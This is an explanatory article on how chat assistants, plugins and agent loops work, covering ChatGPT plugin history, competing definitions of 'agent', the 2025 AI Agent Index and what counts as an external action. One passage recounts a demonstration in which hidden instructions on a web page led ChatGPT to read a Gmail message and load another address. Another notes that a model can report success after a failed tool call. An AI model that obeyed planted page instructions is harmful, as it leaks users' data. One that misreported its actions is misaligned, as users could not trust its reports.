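# AI agents, plugins and chat assistants: what changes when a model can use a browser and act on external services

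## How a model's text becomes an action: tool calls, plugins and loops

By itself, a language model only takes in text, and often images, and produces text. AI products combine a model with ordinary software, and they differ in what they can do. A chat assistant answers a person's messages one turn at a time. A chat assistant with plugins can also use an outside service when the person asks, for example to search for flights or add an entry to a calendar. In an agent, a person sets a goal and the model chooses the steps towards it, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, sending messages and changing files.

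One model can serve in all of these arrangements, and one product can contain them all. ChatGPT, the assistant OpenAI released in November 2022, is an example. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for July 2026 describe a desktop app in which the user picks Chat for quick questions or Work, which OpenAI calls an agent, for longer tasks. Plugins are available in both. The differences come from the surrounding software, particularly which of the model's requests it will carry out and how many times it calls the model before stopping.

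### One tool call, step by step

When OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023, it wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text." It added that this text might contain useful instructions, but another process had to follow them. Engineers now usually call that process the harness. It is the ordinary software around the model that runs things for it, returns the results, enforces permissions and determines whether to continue. A tool is a function that the harness can run in this way, such as a web search, a file edit or a payment. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and gives its inputs.

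OpenAI's announcement used a to-do list manager as its sample plugin. When a user has switched it on and types a request to add "renew passport" to the list, the following happens.

1. The harness assembles the model's input. Along with the user's message it includes a description of the tool: its name, its purpose, the requests it accepts and the inputs that each request needs.
2. The model produces its output. With the description in its input, it can write a tool call where it would otherwise have written a reply, something like `{"tool": "todo_manager.add", "item": "renew passport"}`.
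3. The harness recognises the format. It checks that the tool exists and that the permissions allow the call, asks the user to confirm if the rules require it, and sends a request over the internet to the service that keeps the list. The service adds the entry.
4. The service sends back a result, perhaps `{"status": "created", "id": 7}`, and the harness adds this to the model's input.
5. The model produces output again, this time with the result in front of it: a sentence to the effect that "renew passport" is now on the list. The sentence contains no tool call, so the harness shows it to the user.

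The exact format varies between products. The order of events is much the same everywhere.

The list changes in the third step, which doesn't involve the model. If someone copied the tool call from the second step into a chat window with no tools attached, no list would change. The harness can also hold back a call, refuse it or require the user's approval first, whatever the model has written. Developers can therefore enforce permissions with ordinary code, without relying on the model to behave well.

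The closing sentence in the fifth step is also only text. It usually matches the returned result, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees this, and a model can report success after a call that failed. OpenAI's 2026 help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* warns people who trade through the plugin for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, that "a chat response alone does not confirm that a trade completed," and directs them to check on Coinbase.

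A third consequence is that the model has no information about the service beyond its description. *ChatGPT Plugin for managing a TODO list*, a public walkthrough for building a to-do plugin, explains that a developer with a large service can therefore expose a few functions and leave out the rest. If the description lists only ways to add and read entries, the model cannot request a deletion. The description can also steer the model's behaviour. The one in the walkthrough instructs the model to ask for the user's username if it does not already have it.

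### ChatGPT plugins as OpenAI designed them

OpenAI launched plugins on 23 March 2023 with twelve outside partners, including Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable, Slack and Zapier. To build a plugin, a developer needed an API (a set of requests that a program accepts from other programs) and two accompanying documents.

The first document was a manifest, a short file of labels. The to-do manager's manifest had one name and description for people to read and another name and description for the model. The description for people was "Manages your TODOs!", while the model's was a plainer line about managing a user's to-dos. The manifest also gave a contact address, stated that the service required no login, and pointed to the second document. The second document described the API in a format called OpenAPI (a public standard unrelated to OpenAI) and set out each request the service would accept.

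A service that already had an API needed little new engineering to offer a plugin. Simon Willison, a software developer, built one for Datasette, his open-source tool for publishing databases, within a day of the plugins' launch. Datasette already accepted database queries over the web, and Willison knew from earlier experiments that OpenAI's models could write such queries (Willison 2023, *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*). The input to a tool can therefore be a small program that the model writes and somebody else's server runs.

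Users chose which plugins to switch on at the start of a conversation, and ChatGPT then placed the documentation for those plugins in the model's input. A developer who asked about this step on OpenAI's forum, in *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, quoted the official instructions of the time, which said that OpenAI would insert a compact description, invisible to the user, with the plugin's functions and some examples. According to a guide from MIT Sloan, the business school, users could have up to three plugins active in a session.

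OpenAI promised that plugins would let models carry out "safe, constrained actions" in response to "a user's explicit request". The user explicitly chose to enable the plugin and to type the message, but the model decided whether the message called for the plugin. According to the instructions quoted on the forum, the model might choose to call a plugin if it seemed relevant, and MIT Sloan warned that ChatGPT might not use an enabled plugin at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare*, a news report on the launch, gives the example of a user who asks where to spend a few nights in Paris. The model calls a hotel-booking plugin, receives its data and writes an answer from it, although the user did not mention a plugin or ask for a search of hotel listings.

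This matters little for a lookup. For changes, OpenAI added a second check, at least on paper. Web requests come in several types, of which GET normally fetches something and POST sends data to be acted on. According to the same instructions, OpenAI required developers to build a step in which the user confirmed POST requests. Adding "renew passport" would ordinarily be a POST, so the user would have approved that particular change as well as asked for it. Although this check relied on each developer to build it, it was much firmer than the general promise about explicit requests because it didn't depend on how the model interpreted a sentence.

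OpenAI set tighter limits on the two plugins it ran itself. One was a text-only web browser that could make only GET requests, so it could retrieve pages but not submit forms. OpenAI thought this reduced the safety risks without eliminating them. The other, the code interpreter, ran the model's Python programs in a sealed environment with no internet access, so they could analyse files the user had uploaded but could not contact anything outside it. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the tool less useful and called it the right initial tradeoff.

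With those two closed off, the intended way for ChatGPT to change something elsewhere was through a third-party plugin. The company behind the plugin specified in advance which requests it would accept, and the model could only choose among them and supply the values they needed.

### What became of plugins

ChatGPT's paying subscribers got plugins as a test feature in May 2023, but third-party plugins did not catch on. A June note in Willison's *4 posts tagged “chatgpt-plugins”* (2023) relayed a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that there was not yet a proven market for plugins. The blog post that carried the remark had by then been taken down. Willison himself used the browser and the code interpreter every day but had not found a third-party plugin he kept using. OpenAI kept its own two plugins as ChatGPT features. It released the code interpreter to all paying subscribers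 in July 2023 and moved browsing out of testing that October, after suspending it over the summer.

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI introduced a replacement for the remaining plugins. Users could now build "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with instructions and reference files for a particular purpose. A GPT could also have actions, which OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* defines as connections to external APIs that the builder specifies. An action did the same job as a plugin but was part of a GPT. OpenAI then closed the plugin store. A notice on its developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, gave 19 March 2024 as the date from which users could no longer start conversations with plugins and 9 April as the end date for existing ones. Zapier, a launch partner that links other companies' apps, published the same dates for its customers. OpenAI's stated reason, as quoted in Techopedia's *The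 End of ChatGPT Plugins*, was that GPTs had reached "full feature parity" with plugins and offered more.

In the launch post, OpenAI also predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to models, and offered its plugin format as an early attempt. The standard that took hold was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024 by Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models. Under MCP, a service runs a small program called an MCP server, which holds a list of tools with their descriptions and inputs. The harness of any compatible product can connect to that server, fetch the list, put it in the model's input, pass on the model's tool calls and collect the results. The five steps of the to-do example stay the same. MCP standardizes the format of the messages between the harness and the service, so a company can build one server and use it with assistants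 from several makers. Zapier now directs its former plugin users to its MCP server.

OpenAI also adopted MCP. The guidelines in its *Plugins* documentation require developers to label each tool to show whether it only reads, can destroy something or reaches outside systems. The harness can use these labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, and wrong or missing labels are a common reason OpenAI rejects submissions. The guidelines also ban tool names such as "pick_me" and descriptions that try to make the model prefer a tool over a rival's, which suggests that a description's wording can affect which tool the model calls.

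OpenAI again renamed the products built on these connections, this time to apps, and opened submissions to outside developers on 17 December 2025, as VentureBeat reported. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, developers of approved apps could distribute them as plugins, at first only in Codex, OpenAI's agent for software development. On 9 July a Plugin Directory replaced the App Directory across ChatGPT. In September OpenAI announced that it would retire custom GPTs, which had replaced the original plugins in 2024, and move their creators to the new plugins. The standard retirement date for business customers on its Enterprise plan is 11 December 2026.

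In the 2026 sense, however, a plugin is a bundle that can hold skills (written instructions for a kind of task), apps, templates for administrators and additions to the ChatGPT interface. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* defines an app as the part that connects to a service such as Google Drive or Slack to read information or take supported actions. Some plugins contain only skills and connect to no service, so having a plugin installed no longer implies that ChatGPT can do anything outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Plugins* page for developers also features one plugin that controls the Chrome browser and another that controls the applications on a Mac, both of which offer far more than a list of functions for a single service.

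The older sense of "plugin", a packaged set of tools for one service that the user switches on, is more useful for comparing plugins with agents. Its closest equivalent in ChatGPT today is the app. In 2023 the user chose plugins for each conversation, but ChatGPT now uses any installed plugin when it is relevant to the request.

### The agent loop

Adding "renew passport" to a list takes one tool call. Other requests take several, and nobody can know in advance how many. Suppose the user asks ChatGPT to remove everything already done from the list. The model would first get the list, then might search the user's email for evidence that the passport application was submitted, delete that entry if it finds a confirmation, and move on to the next entry, where the evidence may be in a calendar. A programmer could write a workflow, which fixes the sequence of steps in advance, but would have to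 foresee what each search might find. The alternative is to return each result to the model and let it choose the next step.

Researchers had this kind of loop working before plugins existed. OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only browser. The model issued commands to search, follow a link, scroll or save a quotation, and after each one the software gave it the new state of the page. The loop ended when the model issued a stop command or reached a set limit. ReAct, published by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in October 2022, applied the pattern more generally. Given a few worked examples in its input, a model alternated between writing a line of reasoning and taking an action, and it received the outcome of each action before writing the next line.

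Reduced to its essentials, the agent loop looks like this:

```
history = [tool descriptions, the user's goal]
repeat:
    output = model(history)
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output to the user and stop
    if the permissions allow the call:
        result = run the tool
    else:
        result = "not permitted"
    history = history + [output, result]
```

Each pass through the loop adds the latest tool call and its result to the history, and the model receives the full history on the next pass. A run is the sequence of passes from the request until the loop stops.

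In the simple plugin case, the program would be shorter. It would call the model, run the tool, call the model once more and finish, because a programmer had fixed that sequence in advance. The loop differs only in that **the model's output determines whether another step follows**. If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs another round, and if it is plain text, the run ends. The model, tools and permission checks can all stay the same. Designers normally limit the number of rounds, the time or the cost, so that a model that keeps producing tool calls does not run forever.

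With this change, a request can lead to actions the user didn't mention. The request to put "renew passport" on the list described the action almost exactly, but the user who asked for a tidy list never mentioned email. The model decided partway through the task to search the inbox.

ChatGPT could already use plugins in a loop within two months of their launch. In May 2023 Willison described a demonstration by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, in which ChatGPT used one plugin to load a web page, a second to fetch the latest message from a Gmail account, and then the first again to load another address. (The page contained hidden instructions to do this, which is a separate danger.) Each call depended on the one before, so the harness must already have been returning results to the model and accepting further calls. ChatGPT Work, the agent that OpenAI introduced in July 2026, extends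 the loop to longer tasks across a user's files and connected apps. The user can follow its progress, redirect it and approve important actions as it works.

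## What makes a system an agent

OpenAI calls ChatGPT Work an agent. Other companies use the word for coding tools, customer-service software and browsers that fill in forms, and researchers were arguing over its meaning long before these products existed. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) recalls asking people on Twitter how they defined "agent". He collected 211 definitions, which Google's Gemini model sorted into 13 groups.

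The choice of definition determines which products a rule, a safety test or a survey covers. Most definitions also cover something their authors did not have in mind. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) suspected that each definition "grew directly out of the set of examples" its author was thinking of, and admitted that theirs did too.

### The older definitions

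The best-known definition comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. Under this definition, an agent is anything that can be regarded as taking in its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through effectors. A robot, for example, might have cameras as sensors and arms as effectors.

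The definition covers almost any software. As Franklin and Graesser pointed out, if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. That would include a chat assistant that only answers questions. Russell and Norvig recognized this. They observed that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone enters "2 + 2 =", but that we would learn little from doing so. They offered the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to sort everything into agents and non-agents.

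Franklin and Graesser, of the University of Memphis, wanted a definition that separates agents from other programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in a way that affects what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, they say, because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again. A spell checker attached to a word processor fails for the same reasons. But a spell checker that watched a person type and corrected errors on the fly might well be an agent, although its task is the same.

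A thermostat meets all the conditions, if we accept that it has an agenda. It senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result as a risk of proposing any definition. They also conceded that their class of agents was too large to be useful unless narrowed by further properties, such as the ability to learn.

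Franklin and Graesser's condition that an agent's actions affect what it senses later fits the agent loop closely, since each step the model chooses determines part of what it receives next. They also wrote that an agent needs no other entity to feed it input or make use of its output, and a person does both for a chat assistant without tools. Their definition therefore probably excludes such an assistant, although it counts a thermostat as an agent.

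### Agency as a matter of degree

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and names four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions for how to do it. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

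A person doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system would take only the topic and do the rest, as OpenAI's WebGPT already could to some extent. The user would no longer need, or be able, to specify which papers were relevant.

Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy, the ability to run for a long time without an operator. Many factory robots are autonomous but affect only the product in front of them, so they are not agents in this account. They would probably count as agents under Franklin and Graesser's conditions.

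Since there is no threshold for agency, some unlikely systems acquire a little of it. A program trained to predict what users will click on may shift their interests instead of predicting them better. Chan and colleagues count this as an increase in agency, although nobody gave the program a task in the ordinary sense. They chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers have full control over what their systems do, but they also insist that people remain responsible for any harm.

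Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions published since 1995 and drew out four properties, each with a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals a system can balance and put in order, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They rated four systems:

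| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo on every scale except autonomy, even though AlphaGo picks its own moves for a whole game and ChatGPT-3.5 waits for each message. Part of the reason is that they count effects that a system has through people. A chat assistant can influence what its users think and do, while AlphaGo can influence only a game. They based the ratings on their own judgement and call for measurable versions of the scales. They do not consider a system an agent if it pursues no goal or cannot influence its environment at all.

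### Workflows, agents and loops

Engineers who build products on language models needed a narrower definition. In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, divided "agentic systems" into workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

In a customer support workflow, a model might label an incoming message as a refund request, a technical problem or a general question, and ordinary code would then pass it to a set of instructions for that type. The programmer sets every route in advance. An agent would instead receive the message along with tools for looking up orders, reading help articles and issuing refunds, and the model would choose what to do next after each result.

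Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, because workflows are predictable, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. For many applications, a single model call with retrieved documents is enough.

The line between workflows and agents is less sharp than the two definitions suggest. In one pattern that Anthropic lists under workflows, a central model breaks a task into subtasks that nobody specified beforehand and hands them to other model calls. In another, one model call produces a draft, a second criticizes it, and the two steps repeat. When the task is a complex search, the critic determines whether to search again. In both patterns, the model's output partly controls what happens next, so the difference between a workflow and an agent is how much of the sequence the programmer fixed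 in advance.

Anthropic's definition also does not require an agent to affect the world. A model that spent an hour choosing its own searches and then wrote a summary would count as an agent.

Willison disliked the word "agent" for years because people used it without noticing that they meant different things. In September 2025 he settled on a definition close to Anthropic's: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model.) He included the goal to show that the loop has a stopping condition. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but didn't because in some products one model sets goals for another. He also saw no need to mention memory, since the record of earlier tool calls already serves as short-term memory and extra tools can provide long-term memory.

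Willison (2025) criticizes two other uses of the term. Business people often use "agent" to mean a replacement for a member of staff, which he rejects because software cannot be accountable for what it does. He also quotes OpenAI's press material of October 2025, which defined an agent as "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user," as an example of vagueness. That definition would also cover a program that backs up files every night.

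Willison's definition also covers systems it was not meant to cover. A reader of his Substack newsletter, simonw, thought it as good as any but remarked that it seemed to include modern chatbots. The remark is fair, because a chat assistant that runs several searches before answering is running tools in a loop to achieve a goal. ChatGPT was already chaining plugin calls in May 2023. Under this definition, an assistant in an ordinary chat can be an agent for as long as the loop runs, which may be only half a minute.

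Other writers have added conditions. In June 2025, Willison also recorded a version by the software engineer Solomon Hykes, "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop" (Willison, 2025). He admired it because it joined the loop to the older academic idea of acting on an environment. In *ASTELD*, a scheme for classifying agent platforms, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) require a model that keeps persistent state across interactions, plans several steps, uses external tools, and can act without approval for each step. They say this separates agents from chatbots, which they describe as having no tools, although ChatGPT gained tools in 2023.

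### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed criteria they could apply to real products. They wanted to document the most important agents on the market as of 31 December 2025, and instead of writing another definition they turned the graded properties of Chan and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel into entry requirements. Research queries to language models produced 95 candidates. Thirty made it into the Index. Each had to meet all four agency criteria:

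- **Autonomy.** The system can do most of a task independently, though it may still need its user for critical decisions.
- **Goal complexity.** It can pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into subgoals. The working test is that it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, starting from a description of the task without step-by-step instructions.
- **Environmental interaction.** It can change its surroundings directly, beyond conversing with a user. The working test is write access to a computer and the ability to choose among tools.
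- **Generality.** It can handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new, related tasks.

The remaining criteria concerned importance and convenience. A system needed either substantial public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several industry safety or transparency initiatives. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. The last condition excluded GitHub Copilot, which the Index classes as a narrow coding tool, but not Anthropic's Claude Code, which can do other kinds of work by writing and running code. A product left out of the Index may therefore still be an agent.

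The researchers sorted the 30 systems by how people mainly use them. Twelve are chat applications with agentic tools, such as ChatGPT Agent, Manus and Claude Code. Five are browser-based agents, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. This group also includes agents that operate a phone or desktop directly. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build agents that automate their own processes.

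It was not always obvious which category a product belonged in. The AI Agent Index website lists the product Browser Use under enterprise, while the paper counts it among the browser agents when discussing autonomy. Staufer and colleagues also exclude the web search features of ChatGPT and Claude from the browser group because they mostly retrieve and summarize pages. ChatGPT and Claude are still in the Index as chat applications because of their other tools. A chat assistant whose only tool was web search would fail the write-access test.

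The Index rates autonomy on a five-level scale, from a user who directs everything (level 1) to one who only observes (level 5). Chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3 and wait for the user after each set of actions. Browser agents operate at levels 4 and 5, and users can't easily interrupt some of them before the task is over. Enterprise agents change level between setup and deployment. Someone at a company sets one up at level 1 or 2 by choosing its triggers and permissions. Once deployed, it may run at levels 3 to 5, starting by itself when an email arrives or a database entry changes.

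A single product can also cover much of the scale. Staufer and colleagues put regular chat at level 1 and the "deep research" features of chat products at levels 3 to 5. They note that people who use one chat window for everything may not anticipate which requests will trigger actions on the web.

The AI Agent Index has eight safety fields for each of its 30 systems, covering matters such as guardrails, internal test results and outside testing. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields. The gaps were largest for enterprise platforms (66% of fields), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%). Only Claude Code had information in all eight fields. For 23 systems, the Index found no information about third-party testing. According to its *Further Details* page, 13 systems show frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four disclose any safety evaluation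 of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

These figures measure what developers disclosed. The researchers read public documents and tried some demos but ran no experiments, so a field may be empty because the company ran a test and never published it. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers offered substantive comments.

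### Eight cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on borderline systems, as in the table below. Franklin and Graesser gave the verdict on the thermostat under their 1996 definition. The other verdicts come from applying the published wording of each definition. The last column covers only the Index's agency criteria.

| Case | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Anthropic | Willison | Staufer and colleagues |
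|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No | No: a single fixed function |
| Chat assistant without tools | Yes | Probably not | No | No | No: no tool calls |
| Chat assistant with a single web search | Yes | Probably not | No | No | No: one call, no write access |
| Plugin that books a table on request | Yes | Probably not | No | No | No: one call, one narrow task |
| Fixed workflow | Yes | Usually not | No | No | No: the programmer chose the tools |
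| Research run of 200 searches that writes nothing | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No: no write access |
| Coding agent that asks before each command | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes as a product, unclear in this setting |
| Always-on personal assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic and Willison agree in every row because both define an agent by whether a model chooses the next step. A thermostat has no model, so it isn't an agent under either definition.

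When the booking plugin reserves a table, other diners can no longer have it, whereas the research run changes nothing outside the conversation. Yet Anthropic and Willison would call the research run an agent and the booking plugin a tool, because the model in the research run picks each search based on the previous ones, while the booking takes a single call that the user asked for. The Index excludes both, because it requires a system to choose its own steps and be able to change things outside the conversation. It excludes the research run even though it assigns high autonomy to deep research.

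There is no natural threshold between one search and 200 at which a system becomes an agent. If a harness allows one search per message, the model cannot search again in response to what it finds. If it allows two, the model can do so once. Any cutoff is a convention, though the Index's minimum of three calls is a reasonable one.

Claude Code, the coding agent, asks for permission by default before it edits files or runs commands. The user can refuse any step, but the model still decides what to propose and uses the result to choose the next step. It therefore fits Anthropic's description of agents, which explicitly allows pauses for human feedback. It would not meet the definition used by Li and colleagues, which requires action without approval for each step. The Index includes Claude Code because it can also run with automatic approval, but its tool calls are hardly autonomous for a user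 who never turns that on. Whether it qualifies under the Index therefore depends on whether one judges the product's capabilities or the way a particular user runs it.

Only the personal assistant meets every definition. A prominent example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It runs continuously on the user's computer, takes instructions through messaging services such as WhatsApp, and carries them out by running commands, changing files and contacting other services. It became popular only in late January 2026, after the Index's cut-off date.

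**An agent is a system in which a model, given a goal, chooses its own successive steps and can act on its surroundings.** This definition suits these cases and combines the engineers' criterion of choosing steps with the older literature's criterion of being able to act. The coding agent and the personal assistant meet both criteria. The research run clearly meets only the first. It uses the agent loop, and it would become an agent in the full sense if someone gave it a tool for sending email.

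### Is an agent only a chat assistant with more plugins?

The mechanics of tool calls invite a deflationary argument:

1. A chat assistant and an agent can run the same model.
2. They can use the same tools, by means of the same kind of tool call.
3. An agent's run is a series of tool calls, and a chat assistant with plugins could make any one of them.
4. Systems with the same model and the same tools can differ in how much they do, but they cannot differ in kind.
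5. So an agent is only a chat assistant with more plugins.

Good evidence supports the first two premises. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 systems in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, which also power the best-known chat assistants. Twenty of the 30 support MCP, which OpenAI has also adopted for ChatGPT. The third premise is also true of each individual call.

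The argument's fourth premise is wrong because a system's agency depends on how its parts are arranged as well as which parts it has. A chat assistant with fifty plugins may be able to book tables, send invoices and post to social media, but if its harness allows only one tool call per message, a person has to ask for every step. The same model with only a command line is much more of an agent if its harness returns each result and accepts further calls until the task is finished. Plugins carry out calls once the model has made them, but agency depends on who chooses the next call, which is determined by how the system is arranged.

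Franklin and Graesser's two spell checkers made the same point in 1996. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make it about language models, writing that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and the tools and software around it. Their own ratings are weak evidence for this, since they compare ChatGPT-3.5 without tools to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and the model changed along with the arrangement. The entry for Claude Code in the 2025 Index is a closer match. Staufer and colleagues place it anywhere from level 1 to level 4. In plan mode it is much like a simple chatbot, and with automatic approval it takes many steps without asking. A user can switch between the two without changing the model. (The levels come from documentation, so they describe how the product can operate and not how it performed in a test.)

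The loop differs from a plugin because it is the part of the harness that calls the model, whereas plugins are called by the model. A defender of the argument could still count the loop as a plugin, on the grounds that it is just one more feature and takes only a few lines of code. But "plugin" would then mean any part of the system, and the argument would show only that agents have parts that chat assistants lack.

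Still, the argument is right that the model itself does not change when a harness starts running it in a loop. A model that misreads a web page in a chat can misread it in the same way when it runs as an agent, and Willison points out that AI agents, despite the name, do not form their own goals and intentions as people do. The argument is also right that the change is gradual. Chat assistants that make several tool calls per answer already lie between the fifty-plugin assistant and the command-line agent.

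A chat assistant with a payment plugin can cancel an order or move money in one call, while a model running in a loop with only a search tool can do neither, however long it runs. Adding a plugin to an existing agent can therefore have greater consequences than adding the loop did. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accordingly recommend reassessing an agent whenever its tools or deployment change, even if the model stays the same.

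## External action: the difference between reading, writing and undoing

Moving money is an external action, whereas an ordinary web search is not. **An external action is a change to something outside the conversation that remains after someone deletes the conversation.**

An assistant's action is external if its result remains after the user deletes the chat. A packing list written in a reply is deleted with the chat, but a list the assistant saved to the user's notes app through a plugin remains. The same test works for files. OpenAI gave its 2023 code interpreter temporary disk space and a session that lasted no longer than the chat, so a file the model wrote there was part of the conversation, unlike a file on the user's own laptop.

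### Six steps towards a new passport

People often treat three questions about a step as one: whether it changes anything, whether anyone can undo the change, and how far the change reaches. The table shows the answers separately for an agent helping someone renew a passport.

| Step | Does a change outlast the conversation? | Can the user undo it? | How far does it reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web for the fee | Only an entry in the search company's log | Normally nothing to undo | The search company |
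| Opening a page whose address contains the passport number | Yes: the site's operator now has the number | No | The operator and anyone who sees its logs |
| Saving a draft email | Yes | Yes, by deleting it | The user's mailbox |
| Editing a file of travel plans on the user's laptop | Yes | If an earlier version exists | The file and whoever relies on it |
| Sending the email | Yes | Not once it has arrived | The recipients and anyone they forward it to |
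| Paying the fee | Yes | Sometimes, if the payee or a bank agrees | The payer, the payee and their banks |

The web search is hard to classify because the search company will probably log the query, and the log will outlast the chat. Taken literally, the definition would make every search an external action, and the term would then be useless for telling reading from writing. Web engineers faced the same problem. Writing from Amazon to a web standards mailing list in 1995, Shel Kaphan defined a side effect as a change to a server's later behaviour that users or their software can detect. His definition excludes log entries and records of when someone last opened a file. He admitted that the distinction was "somewhat fuzzy", since somebody could write a program that made financial transactions based on the length of a log file. Still, his definition sensibly treats an ordinary search as having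 no side effects.

A log entry matters more when it contains something private. Suppose the agent opens `https://passport-help.example/status?number=123456789`. The browser sends the part after the site's name, including the passport number, to the site's server, which will probably log it. The site may behave as it did before, so under Kaphan's definition there might be no side effect. But the operator now has the number, and deleting the chat will not undo the disclosure. The request is therefore an external action, even though its only apparent purpose was to read a page. A search query that included the passport number would disclose it too.

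The other four steps all change a record or move money, but those with larger consequences aren't always harder to undo. Creating the draft is an external action, but the user can reverse it in a second. A payment may have larger consequences than an email, but the payee can return the money, whereas someone who has read an email can't be made to forget what it said.

### What counts as a safe request on the web

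*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard for the messages that browsers and websites exchange, separates reading from writing. It calls a type of request "safe" if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", so the sender does not ask for or expect a change on the server. GET is safe, but POST, PUT (which replaces something) and DELETE are not.

This definition concerns what the sender asks for, so a safe request can still change things. Fielding and colleagues give the example of a server that logs every request and crashes when its storage fills up. They also note that clicking an advertisement often charges the advertiser. Both requests are safe under the standard because the sender asked only for a page.

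The rule exists largely for automated software. Search engine crawlers follow millions of links, and some browsers load pages before the user clicks on them. Neither could work if following a link might delete something. People rely on the rule too. Henri Sivonen argued in a mailing-list discussion of web forms that anyone who sees a link can reasonably expect a safe retrieval, while a button is a sign that pressing it may do something unsafe.

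Websites should ensure that following a link doesn't change data, but some have not. ImperialViolet (2005), the blog of a Google employee, describes an early wiki-like site with a "Delete this page" link at the bottom of every page. Google's crawler followed the links and wiped out the site. In May 2005, *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) discussed reports that Google's Web Accelerator, a program that loaded links in advance to speed up browsing, was doing so inside password-protected applications, where it could trigger every "delete this" link on a page. Some developers had added a pop-up asking users to confirm, but the Accelerator bypassed it by requesting the link's address directly.

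The standard at the time specified only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve, and Willison noted that this phrase officially allowed exceptions. The stricter 2022 version requires that if an address such as `page?do=delete` performs an unsafe action, the site's owner must disable that action for safe requests such as GET.

A browser that can make only GET requests, like the one OpenAI gave ChatGPT in 2023, also relies on sites following the HTTP standard, under which GET should only retrieve information. It cannot place an order on a site that follows the standard, which removes a large class of possible accidents. It can still trigger a deletion on a site that breaks the standard, particularly if it is logged in as the user, as the Web Accelerator in effect was. It can also leak private data by including it in the address it requests. Fielding and colleagues warn about this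 risk for forms that use GET, and in some cases recommend POST, which a GET-only browser cannot use, because it carries the data in the body of the request.

Even a request with a body can be safe. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), a draft addition to the standard, proposes a type of request that sends content to a server for processing and gets a result back without asking for any change. This would be convenient for long searches. But "safe" describes only what happens to the server's records and does not cover secrecy, so an agent limited to safe requests could still send a whole document to a stranger's server.

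### Undoing a change

The wiki's owner emailed Google to ask for the site back, and ImperialViolet's author believed that Google had recovered the pages from its crawler's copies. If so, the deletion was reversible only because someone else had copies. Many changes an agent can make are likewise reversible only if a copy exists. For example, a user can reverse an edit to a travel plan only if the computer kept the previous version, and the model may have no way of knowing whether it did when it makes the edit.

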